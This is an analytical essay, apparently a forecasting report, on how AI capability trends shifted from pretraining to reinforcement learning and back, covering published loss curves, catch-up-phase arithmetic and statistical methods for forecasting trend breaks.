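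SemiAnalysis disputed the reports, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had held it back to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI replied that both accounts could be true, because Anthropic would have sold a dramatically better model even at a high price. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for the best version of o1, its first reasoning model.

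Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, whose newsletter is often sceptical of claims about AI, argued that December that it was premature to declare scaling dead. They agreed that the old approach had ended with models of GPT-4's class, which had used most of the easily available text. But outsiders didn't know whether developers had tried the obvious next ideas, such as training on video, and failed. They also couldn't tell whether any larger models remained unreleased because of technical faults, disappointing results or a long effort to improve them.

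Narayanan and colleagues didn't think that a stall in pretraining would mean a stall in capability. They thought inference compute still offered plenty of easy gains and could raise capability quickly, though unpredictably and more in some fields than in others. They also advised against deferring to company insiders, whose views had reversed within weeks and tended to suit their fundraising. Sutskever, for example, had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once his own company had far less compute.

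The next two OpenAI releases seemed to confirm that pretraining had stalled. GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, was received with disappointment when it came out in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Each numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 calculations if the pattern had held. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

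OpenAI could hardly have spared the chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. You estimates that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run could have tied up half its chips for three months when it also needed them for customers and experiments. Reasoning training offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the compute. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) inferred that OpenAI thought the returns from more pretraining were weak compared with those from reinforcement learning. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of chips will use them where they help most. But if returns are weak, they might not improve even after new data centres end the chip shortage.

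Josh You expected no training run to reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, it would have reached 10^27 FLOP in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives fivefold a year as the average growth rate since 2020, so a forecaster who relied on that average could easily have missed a pause in the largest pretraining runs.

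Capability kept improving. The faster ECI trend that came with reasoning models began in September 2024, two months before the reports of disappointing runs, so people who inferred a general slowdown from those reports were already wrong. Pretraining also recovered, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026.

### Overestimating an input and underestimating its replacement

Some forecasters in this record overestimated how long compute would keep growing at the rate they had measured, and others assumed that capability growth would slow when compute growth did. Cotra made neither mistake, but was wrong because another input grew faster than she expected.

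| Forecast | Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Brockman, 2018 | Compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months for several years | Growth fell to about fourfold a year | Overestimated compute growth |
| Carey, 2018 | The trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years | It ended at about the time of writing | None, as an upper limit |
| Garfinkel, 2019 | Dependence on compute is a reason to expect slower progress | Compute slowed, but other drivers grew | Gave too little weight to other inputs |
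| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI around 2050 | Effective compute grew three times as fast as forecast | Underestimated algorithms |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The trend breaks by 2025, and algorithms only partly compensate | It had already broken, and capability growth later sped up | Expected capability to slow with compute |
| Common view after GPT-4, 2023 | A much larger GPT-5 carries progress | GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 | Overestimated growth in pretraining |

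The two mistakes about compute push a capability forecast in opposite directions, so a forecaster can predict capabilities correctly despite being wrong about compute. Brockman told Congress that breakthroughs would "continue apace or even accelerate" as compute grew. They did continue, although compute grew far more slowly than he expected. Someone who checked only his capability forecast would have thought his compute forecast was sound.

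None of these forecasters got a date right for the right reason. Lohn and Musser came closest, because compute growth did slow before their deadline, but it slowed years before cost or chip supply could have forced it to. Cotra's revised median of 2040 moved closer to today's forecasts mainly because she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative AI. Carey's range was correct as a limit but too wide to use as a date. Narayanan and colleagues reasoned best about the change in driver, because they treated the futures of pretraining and capability as separate questions, but they gave no dates for either.

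## How long reinforcement learning could carry the trend

When reinforcement learning took over from larger pretraining runs as the main driver of progress, developers were spending very little on it. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that raising the spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were trying to reach hundreds of millions or billions. Spending on reinforcement learning could therefore grow much faster than the total budget for a long time. In 2025 several forecasters tried to work out when this faster growth would end and how much progress would slow afterwards.

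### The length of the catch-up phase

Let s be the share of training compute that reinforcement learning takes at the start. Let g_R be the growth rate of reinforcement-learning compute and g_T the growth rate of total training compute, both in log units a year. The share grows at the difference between the two rates, so it reaches 1 when s × e^((g_R − g_T) × t) = 1. Taking logarithms gives the length of the catch-up phase:

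t = ln(1/s) / (g_R − g_T)

If reinforcement learning starts with 1 per cent of total compute, ln(1/s) is 4.6. If reinforcement-learning compute grows tenfold every four months, g_R is 6.9 per year, and if total compute grows fourfold a year, g_T is 1.4 per year. The phase then lasts 4.6 / (6.9 − 1.4) = 0.83 years, or 10 months. In that time reinforcement-learning compute grows about 320-fold and total compute 3.2-fold.

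The table gives the length of the phase in months for other values, with the total still growing fourfold a year.

| Starting share | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months | Tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 13 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 20 | 90 |

Even a large error in the starting share changes the forecast little. At a tenfold rise every four months, a starting share ten times smaller adds only five months. The growth rate matters far more, because a slower ramp-up stretches the phase to years. In practice the phase also ends before the share reaches 1, since reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to work on. If a developer stops at half the budget, the phase lasts 8.5 months instead of 10.

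The size of the gain is harder to pin down, but OpenAI's first two big reasoning models give a rough idea. OpenAI said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly meaning the compute for reinforcement learning, and released it four months later. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 on the ECI and o3 at 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points. On Anthropic's version of the index the gain is 6.5 points. Crediting all of it to compute, and assuming that each further tenfold rise brings as much, gives these rates:

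- During the catch-up phase, three tenfold rises a year bring 13 to 20 points a year. The ECI frontier has risen by 14.
- After it, fourfold growth a year is 0.6 of a tenfold rise and brings 3 to 4 points a year.

If compute for reinforcement learning had been the only driver, the trend would have lost about three quarters of its slope once the phase ended. Starting from a 1 per cent share of the total, this compute could rise tenfold twice beyond the growth of the total. Those two rises would add 9 to 13 points, or less than a year of progress.

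### Josh You's forecast

Josh You made the best-known forecast of this kind for Epoch AI in May 2025. The formula needs a starting share, and OpenAI had not published one, so he looked for clues in other companies' models:

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Compared with pretraining its base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 calculations (about $1 million) | About 20% |
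| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | Under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 | Under 0.01% |

Josh You gave most weight to DeepSeek-R1 because it scored about as well as o1. Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on worked solutions from other companies' reasoning models, so their low figures are weak evidence of what it takes to advance the frontier.

The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 calculations. DeepSeek-R1's figure is 0.6 per cent of that, which gives a catch-up phase of 11 months under the formula. If o3 used ten times as much as R1, it was already at 6 per cent, and six months of the catch-up phase remained.

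Josh You concluded that reinforcement-learning compute would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that, it would grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well. He wrote that the scaling might stall sooner if developers ran short of hard problems with checkable answers, if the training did not carry over to fields outside mathematics and coding, or if each successful run needed many costly experiments. But he allowed that better data or algorithms might account for most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

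### The price of longer reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in October 2025 that the end of the phase would be worse than Josh You had suggested, because reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently.

Part of Ord's argument is his estimate that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per calculation as pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets a correction on every token it tries to predict. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. DeepSeek-R1's training involved about 2 trillion generated tokens. If a typical answer ran to 10,000 tokens, that is 200 million answers and at most 200 million bits.

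The rest of the argument relies on two charts that OpenAI showed when it launched o1. They give scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A hundredfold rise in reinforcement-learning compute took the score from about 33 to 66 per cent. A hundredfold rise in inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer, took it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Scores near 0 or 100 per cent move less easily than scores in the middle, so it is fairer to compare the logarithms of the odds. On that scale the first gain is 1.4 and the second 2.8, so each tenfold rise in reinforcement-learning compute brought half the gain of a tenfold rise in inference compute. A later chart for o3 fits the same pattern, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

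Ord estimates that using ten times the compute for reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as tripling the reasoning length. Matching the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would need a million times the reinforcement learning compute. Developers had already made one million-fold increase at little cost because they started from almost none. Another would multiply the total cost of training by a million.

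Ord also thought that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching models to use long chains of thought well. The extra training added about 1 per cent to the cost of o1, but its chains were about 30 times as long, and the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. He therefore expected less progress from training compute than forecasters had assumed, and longer timelines.

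The cost argument depends on how much a company spends on running its models. Suppose reinforcement learning already takes half of a training budget T. Increasing it tenfold raises the budget to 5.5T, an extra 4.5T. Getting the same gain by having the model reason three times as long costs an extra 2D, where D is what the company spends on running the model. The larger training run is cheaper whenever D is more than 2.25 times T, and Ord himself noted that the leading companies already spend more on running models than on training them. A company with enough customers should therefore pay for at least one more tenfold rise. If it puts a tenth of all its compute into training, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, that rise would take reinforcement learning from 5 to 50 per cent of the company's compute. Another tenfold rise would not be possible until its total compute grows.

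Before Ord, Ho and Berg had used Epoch AI's benchmark data to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they took to be its base model. They attributed the gain about equally to reinforcement learning itself and to the longer answers. Ord followed them in comparing these two models but attributed most of the gain to the longer answers. One reply to Ord was that a developer can train the next model on the best long answers, and that model may reach the same result in fewer tokens.

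Ryan Greenblatt estimated a smaller overall effect. In 2025 he thought that scaling up reinforcement learning had probably pushed progress somewhat above trend, but had not caused a break as large as the one deep learning caused after AlexNet. He also expected AI systems to help build the training environments. If he was right, progress would slow less when the phase ended.

### Capability gains without lower pretraining loss

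None of these forecasters could see how much each stage of training contributed inside a frontier company. OpenAI published its pretraining loss in November 2026, and Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not affect this loss, so a model that has the same loss as its predecessor but scores higher must have gained from something other than pretraining.

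机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures behind the charts. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

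| From | To | Change in loss | Change in AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | None | +2.9 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | +7.6 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | About none | +15.5 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | −0.002 | +22 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | −0.028 | +10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | −0.002 | +4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | −0.011 | +4.8 |

Later stages of training were clearly the main driver at both companies in 2024 and early 2025, and at OpenAI they added about twice as much as a much larger pretraining run did. About three quarters of the Sonnet gain came with the move from Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which did not use long reasoning, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did. The equal losses also support Ho and Berg's choice of models, since the base model had not improved in between.

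However, the figures can't settle Ord's dispute with Ho and Berg. Kaplan attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, but benchmark scores also rise when a model reasons for longer, and the loss measures neither effect.

The Fable rows are the most useful for judging how long the driver lasts. Between June and August 2026, Anthropic's best released model gained 4.7 points while its loss barely moved. The catch-up phase Josh You describes should have ended by about then, but post-training was still producing gains as large as those that came with a clearly lower loss. Each difference comes from a single comparison, though, and index scores have errors of a point or two.

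### Pretraining came back in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model has a loss of 0.732.

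According to thezvi, Ord suspected that the shape of this graph was an artefact of measurement. The known change in measurement is that OpenAI replaced its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary and splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token is harder to predict. If it produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on the old scale, and most of its improvement over GPT-4's 0.91 would not show in the raw figures. Correcting for this would make the earlier decline steeper and reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to roughly fourfold.

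Adjusting for the earlier tokenizer change would not remove the 2026 fall in loss, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. A more worrying possibility is that OpenAI trained its newer models on more code. It measures the loss on its own codebase, so this would lower the loss without making the models better in general. Microsoft's results make this less likely to be the full explanation. Its MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same text with the same tokenizer. That is about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far below the 2024 figure of 0.90, so another company had made a similar advance.

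Anthropic's loss shows a weaker version of the same change. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. The strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, is at 0.237, and an unreleased November model is at 0.225. Counting the unreleased model, the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier pace. Some of the drop to 0.250 may have happened in early 2026, because the published list skips the models between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never stalled.

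OpenAI's capability scores did not rise faster when its pretraining sped up. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, its AECI score rose by 22 points, or 24 a year, while its pretraining loss stayed flat. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points in 19 months, or 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. The earlier rate includes the one-off jump from adding reasoning, so the slowdown is smaller than these rates suggest. But if a lower loss helped as much as it had for GPT-4.5, at about 10 points for every 0.028, pretraining alone should have added about 50 points.

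METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and improving this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's balance between lowering loss and improving token use may have shifted over time. On this reading, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length during the years of flat loss, and in 2026 better pretraining made up for slower gains from reasoning. One source of progress would then have replaced the other while the total rate stayed nearly constant. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the capability gained from a given drop in loss varies too much to test it with published numbers.

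Pretraining may itself have been in a catch-up phase. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes, as the null hypothesis to beat, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large model had yet used. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, applied the whole backlog at once, and then scaled up quickly with spare compute. OpenAI's own explanation, long-term research and investment in compute, fits this hypothesis.

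If gw is right, nobody should extend the 2026 slope. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes both the stall and the recovery. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, the loss would reach that range between late January and March 2027 at the 2026 slope, and between August 2027 and February 2028 at the average slope.

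### The 2025 forecasts a year and a half later

Growth in reinforcement-learning compute must have slowed a great deal since o3, as the arithmetic of the catch-up phase implied. If the compute had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have grown about 56,000-fold by November 2026. From a starting point of 6 × 10^24 calculations, that would be more than 600 times the compute used in the largest known training run.

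The date is harder to check, because companies do not publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. xAI seems to have been the first to use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, based on a chart from its Grok 4 launch in July 2025, two months after Josh You's forecast. Other companies took longer. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that increases in reinforcement-learning compute were still producing major gains.

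Capability growth did not slow on the measures that span the period. The ECI frontier rose faster in 2026 than in 2025. Reinforcement-learning compute alone would have added only 3 or 4 points a year, according to the calculation from o1 and o3. Josh You had said only that progress might slow, and that better data and algorithms might prevent this. Ord was more definite that timelines would be longer, and so far he has been wrong.

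Both left out the return of pretraining. When Ord wrote, OpenAI's pretraining loss had been nearly flat for two and a half years, and he treated pretraining as permanently stalled. Five months later, pretraining was improving faster than at any time since GPT-4. Both forecasts also left out AI's own contribution to research, although METR thinks it caused most of Anthropic's later speed-up.

The forecasts also measured progress by compute, which was a poor guide to Anthropic's models. Most of the company's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 calculations, so its training runs can hardly have grown fourfold a year from the 10^26 frontier of early 2025. If total compute stays flat, the formula predicts an even sharper slowdown after the catch-up phase. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithms are improving so fast that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 calculations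 in a single run. He still expects experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning to use huge amounts of compute. Ord was right that bigger training runs would stop driving the trend, at least at Anthropic, but wrong about what would follow.

The fast phase may also have lasted longer at the frontier than the formula allows because the frontier line follows whichever company is ahead, and companies need not start their catch-up phases together. After METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so each company had sped up only once. He asked why the second break should not simply be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic. Popst argued in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the ECI sped up at least 18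 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so the cause may be a temporary ramp-up of expensive methods from very low levels.

The Sonnet figures are evidence against a late start for reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in the eight months to February 2025 with no change in loss. That is about 16 points a year, as fast as the frontier was moving. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this is weaker evidence against nostalgebraist than it first appears, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making its training runs larger.

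The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If Anthropic is in a catch-up phase that began in late 2025, its scores' growth should slow towards the old rate within about a year, even if its staff keep handing more work to AI. If AI labour is the cause, growth should stay as fast or speed up for as long as that labour keeps growing.

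## How to represent uncertainty about the switch

As of December 2026, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a catch-up phase or AI labour is causing the company's faster progress, so a forecast for 2028 has to allow for both. Forecasters are uncertain about when the growth rate will change, what it will be afterwards, and which forecasting approach to trust.

The date of a switch can differ from the date of a break, because a switch may not change the slope. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new driver has a 60 per cent chance of becoming dominant within three years, and that half of such switches change the growth rate noticeably. The chance of a break from this cause is then 30 per cent. The rules below for dates apply to breaks.

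### Hazard rates and the age of a trend

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a break occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If the hazard is a constant λ per year, the chance that a trend lasts at least t more years is e^(−λt). At λ = 0.1, a trend has a 74 per cent chance of lasting at least three more years, however long it has already lasted.

Nobody knows λ for AI capabilities, but the age of a trend is evidence about it, because a trend with a high hazard would probably have broken already. The traditional way to use this evidence is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S events in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that time has no natural division into trials, so the rule's answer depends on the division chosen. After a decade without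 an earthquake, the rule gives a 67 per cent chance of another decade without one if the decade counts as one trial, and 52 per cent if it counts as ten.

Their version uses an unknown constant rate instead of trials. It also adds one imaginary break to the record, since otherwise a trend that had never broken would get no chance of ever breaking. After T years without a break, the plausible values of λ then have the density T × e^(−λT), which makes rates far above 1/T unlikely. Averaging the survival chance over that density gives

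∫ e^(−λt) × T × e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had derived the same formula in a different way. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumed that there is nothing special about when an observer sees a phenomenon, so the observer is equally likely to see it at any point in its life. The phenomenon then has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. From this, Gott calculated with 95 per cent confidence that the human species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

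Under this rule the hazard is 1/T today and falls as the trend ages. The result depends heavily on when the trend began, since the hazard is 17 per cent a year for a six-year-old trend and 50 per cent for a two-year-old one. Two forecasters looking at the same plot can therefore give different probabilities that a capability trend will last three more years. One who dates the trend from six years ago gives it a 6/9, or 67 per cent, chance. One who thinks a new trend began two years ago, with reasoning models, gives it 2/5, or 40 per cent.

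Counting past breaks removes part of this problem. For S breaks in a fixed period of T years, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of no break in the next t years at

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

METR's data go back almost eight years. If they contain one break, in 2024, the chance of three more years without another break is (8/11)², or 53 per cent. If the speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025 counts as a second break, the chance falls to 38 per cent. The forecasters now have to agree on the number of breaks, which they can look for in the data.

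Evidence from other technologies helps more. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Laplace's rule overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50 per cent chance in the first period. It recommends choosing that first probability from comparable cases. In the formula for a trend's survival, a forecaster can do this by adding T₀ years to its age:

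(T + T₀) / (T + T₀ + t)

The growth rate of processor performance changed about once every 11 years. With T₀ = 11, the six-year-old trend has an 85 per cent chance of lasting three more years and the two-year-old trend 81 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 27 points to 4. But these chances now depend mostly on the choice of T₀, and 11 years is probably too long for AI because spending grows much faster than it did in the chip industry. With T₀ = 4, the chances fall to 77 and 67 per cent.

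### Raising the hazard near a known limit

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that Gott's argument does not support the forecasts Gott made with it. The argument is valid for a phenomenon whose age the observer does not know. Once the age T is known, the chance of lasting t more years is

Π(T + t) / Π(T)

where Π(T) is the chance, judged beforehand, that such a phenomenon lasts at least T years. This equals Gott's formula only if Π falls in proportion to 1/T. Caves would therefore use the rule only for phenomena that have "no identifiable time scales".

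Caves illustrates the point with baseball. By 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every club had the same chance each year gave 26 per cent. The White Sox won in 2005. One win is weak evidence for either estimate, but the second used relevant information that Gott's rule leaves out.

Gott defended the rule in *Space Longevity* with a test on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. The 95 per cent intervals held for 94.55 per cent of them. Caves's analysis would predict this success, because the argument fits a group of leaders picked on an arbitrary date. The intervals are also very wide, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a two-year-old trend, that is between 19 more days and 78 more years.

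AI trends have identifiable time scales, such as the length of a catch-up phase, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the time until about 2028, when Whitfill and colleagues projected that OpenAI's compute growth would start to slow.

A forecaster can add an extra chance of a break around such a date, equal to the probability that the limit takes effect then times the probability that nothing compensates for it. If these are 70 and 50 per cent for a compute slowdown in 2028, the extra chance is 35 per cent. With a background hazard of 0.15 a year, a trend that reaches the start of 2028 then has a 56 per cent chance of surviving that year (e^(−0.15) × 0.65), instead of 86 per cent.

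| Chance that the trend is unbroken at the end of | Background hazard only | With a limit in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 86% | 86% |
| 2028 | 74% | 48% |
| 2029 | 64% | 41% |

The forecaster should keep the background hazard in the calculation, because breaks can come years before any known limit, as the slowdown in AI training compute around 2018 did. The date of the limit is also uncertain, so the extra hazard should be spread over several years. If compute keeps growing after 2028, the forecaster should move the extra hazard later. If compute slows and capability does not, the forecaster can remove it.

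The second probability is easy to set too high, as the forecasts of a slowdown after the catch-up phase in reinforcement learning showed.

### The growth rate after a break

The spread of past growth rates is the natural evidence for what the new one might be. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) built a Bayesian method on this idea. They divide the history of a series into regimes, each with its own average level, persistence and size of shocks. They treat these parameters as draws from a common distribution, and estimate its centre and spread from the regimes seen so far. If past regimes are similar, the next one will probably be similar too, so the forecast after a break is narrower than if they differ widely.

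The forecast itself combines many possible futures:

- At each step the series stays in its current regime with probability p, which the method estimates mainly from how long the current regime has lasted.
- If it leaves, the method draws new parameters from the common distribution.
- The final forecast weights every possible number and timing of breaks by its probability.

Forecasts for the next few months therefore stay close to the current regime, and forecasts for later years move towards the spread of all regimes. Pesaran and colleagues also suggest letting p depend on measured variables. For AI, these could be chip orders and announced capital spending, which show a slowdown in inputs a year or more before it can affect capability.

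They tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks in monthly data from 1947 to 1997, then forecast the rate for 1998 to 2002. The method's typical forecast error was 1.36 percentage points, against 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history and 2.00 for one fitted to the last five years. In 2001 and 2002, two thirds of the actual rates fell in the outer tenth of the range forecast by a version that assumed no new breaks. The test favoured the method, because all 60 forecasts started from December 1997 and interest rates later fell sharply, apparently after a break around the end of 2000.

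AI has had too few regimes to estimate how much its growth rate varies between them, so a forecaster has to use an estimate from another technology. The four changes in the growth rate of processor performance multiplied it by 1.9, 0.49, 0.55 and 0.76. In logarithms, these factors have a mean of −0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.61. A typical change therefore multiplies growth by 0.8, and about two thirds of changes multiply it by between 0.43 and 1.45. If growth starts at 2 log units a year, it would be around 1.6 after a change, with a range of 0.9 to 2.9. Four changes in one mature technology are weak evidence, and the true range is surely wider.

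This calculation centres the new rate on the latest one, while Pesaran and colleagues centre it on the average of all past regimes. The difference matters when growth has recently sped up. METR's horizon has grown 1.9 log units a year since 2023 but only about 1.3 a year since 2019, so a forecaster who averages over all regimes expects a break to slow growth even without any limit on inputs.

Unforeseen breaks need forecasting methods that recover quickly. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, found that the most damaging breaks shift the average of a series, because most forecasting models continue to pull their forecasts back towards the old average. Their example is M1, a measure of British cash and current accounts. When banks began paying interest on current accounts in 1984, people put more money in them, and an equation that had worked for almost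 a decade kept forecasting falls in M1 during its fastest rise on record.

Clements and Hendry recommend two remedies for forecast bias after a break. Differencing rewrites the model in terms of changes, so that each forecast starts from the latest observation instead of the old average. This removed the bias from the M1 equation. An intercept correction adds the model's recent error to all its later forecasts. Both remedies make forecasts less precise, and neither predicts the break.

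Correcting forecasts by the latest error can make them less precise. On the ECI, the best score was 2.5 points below Epoch AI's line in late August 2026 and 6 points above it in early November. A forecaster who corrected by the latest error would have raised every later forecast by 8.5 points between those dates, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Averaging the two errors, as Clements and Hendry did for M1, gives a steadier correction of 1.75 points.

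How much a forecast adapts to recent changes should depend on how far ahead it goes. Clements and Hendry describe a test that compared forecasting methods, including the Norwegian central bank's model. In forecasts over 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and a rule that continued the latest change did worst. When the same period was split into three, with new forecasts for each part, that rule did best. For AI, this favours using METR's recent slope for forecasts a few quarters ahead and giving more weight to the long-run slope for forecasts several years ahead.

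Other methods take the correction from an earlier episode or from other series. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021, uses a model's errors in the 1970s, when inflation had last surged. *postshock* (2026), a software package, uses other series that went through a similar shock. AI forecasters have few such sources because the arrival of reasoning models is the only comparable episode for these measures.

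### Weighting the possibilities

A forecaster can now combine the date and the rate. Suppose a milestone is 4 log units away, a 55-fold rise in capability, and growth is 2 log units a year. After one year, the growth rate has a 50 per cent chance of staying at 2, a 30 per cent chance of falling to 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance of rising to 4. Two log units remain at that point.

| Growth after the first year | Probability | Time for the remaining 2 log units | Arrival |
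|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 50% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 30% | 4 years | 5 years |

The median arrival is 2 years and the mean is 2.8. A forecaster who averages the growth rates first gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.95, which puts arrival at 1 + 2/1.95, or about 2.0 years. That matches the median but leaves out the 30 per cent chance of waiting five years. The mean is later because time is distance divided by speed, so the slow case adds three years to the median wait while the fast case shortens it by only six months.

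The median gives little warning of the risk either. The weight on slow growth could rise from 30 to 49 per cent, all taken from the middle case, without moving the median. Just above 50 per cent, the median would jump to five years. Publishing the chance of arrival by each date is more useful. Here that chance is 20 per cent after a year and a half and 70 per cent after two years, and it doesn't rise again until the fifth year.

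The date of the break matters as much as the new rate. If growth falls to 0.5 after τ years instead of one, with τ below 2, the milestone arrives after

τ + (4 − 2τ)/0.5 = 8 − 3τ years

The milestone is eight years away if the slowdown starts today and 3.5 years away if it starts in 18 months, so each month of delay brings the milestone forward by three months. A full forecast would therefore draw the date of the slowdown from the hazard curve and the new rate from the spread of past changes, calculate the arrival date, and repeat this thousands of times.

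The same method applies to the choice between forecasting approaches. Suppose a forecaster gives the four approaches the weights below, and each approach's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.64 log units, the random-walk figure for three years.

| Approach | Weight | Growth over three years (log units) |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the overall trend | 40% | 3.6 |
| Projecting each input | 25% | 2.4 |
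| Curves that level off | 15% | 1.2 |
| AI speeding up its own development | 20% | 5.4 |

The average forecast is 3.3 log units. Its variance has two parts, the variance within each approach and the variance between their central forecasts:

0.64² + [0.4 × 0.3² + 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.15 × 2.1² + 0.2 × 2.1²] = 0.41 + 1.78 = 2.19

The standard deviation of the combined forecast is 1.48, more than twice that of any single approach. Disagreement between the approaches accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance, so refining the error bars of one approach would barely narrow the forecast.

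Forecasters can use past data to weight the approaches when some fit it better than others. Pesaran and colleagues weighted models with different numbers of past breaks by how probable each made the observed interest rates. The model with six breaks got 82 per cent of the weight, the one with seven got 18, and those with fewer got almost nothing. AI data give much less basis for preferring one model to another. For the four curves that predicted METR's task results equally well, this procedure would have barely changed the forecaster's initial weights. Clements and Hendry report that pooling forecasts has worked well in economics, and that breaks are one reason it can help.

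### How published AI forecasts show uncertainty

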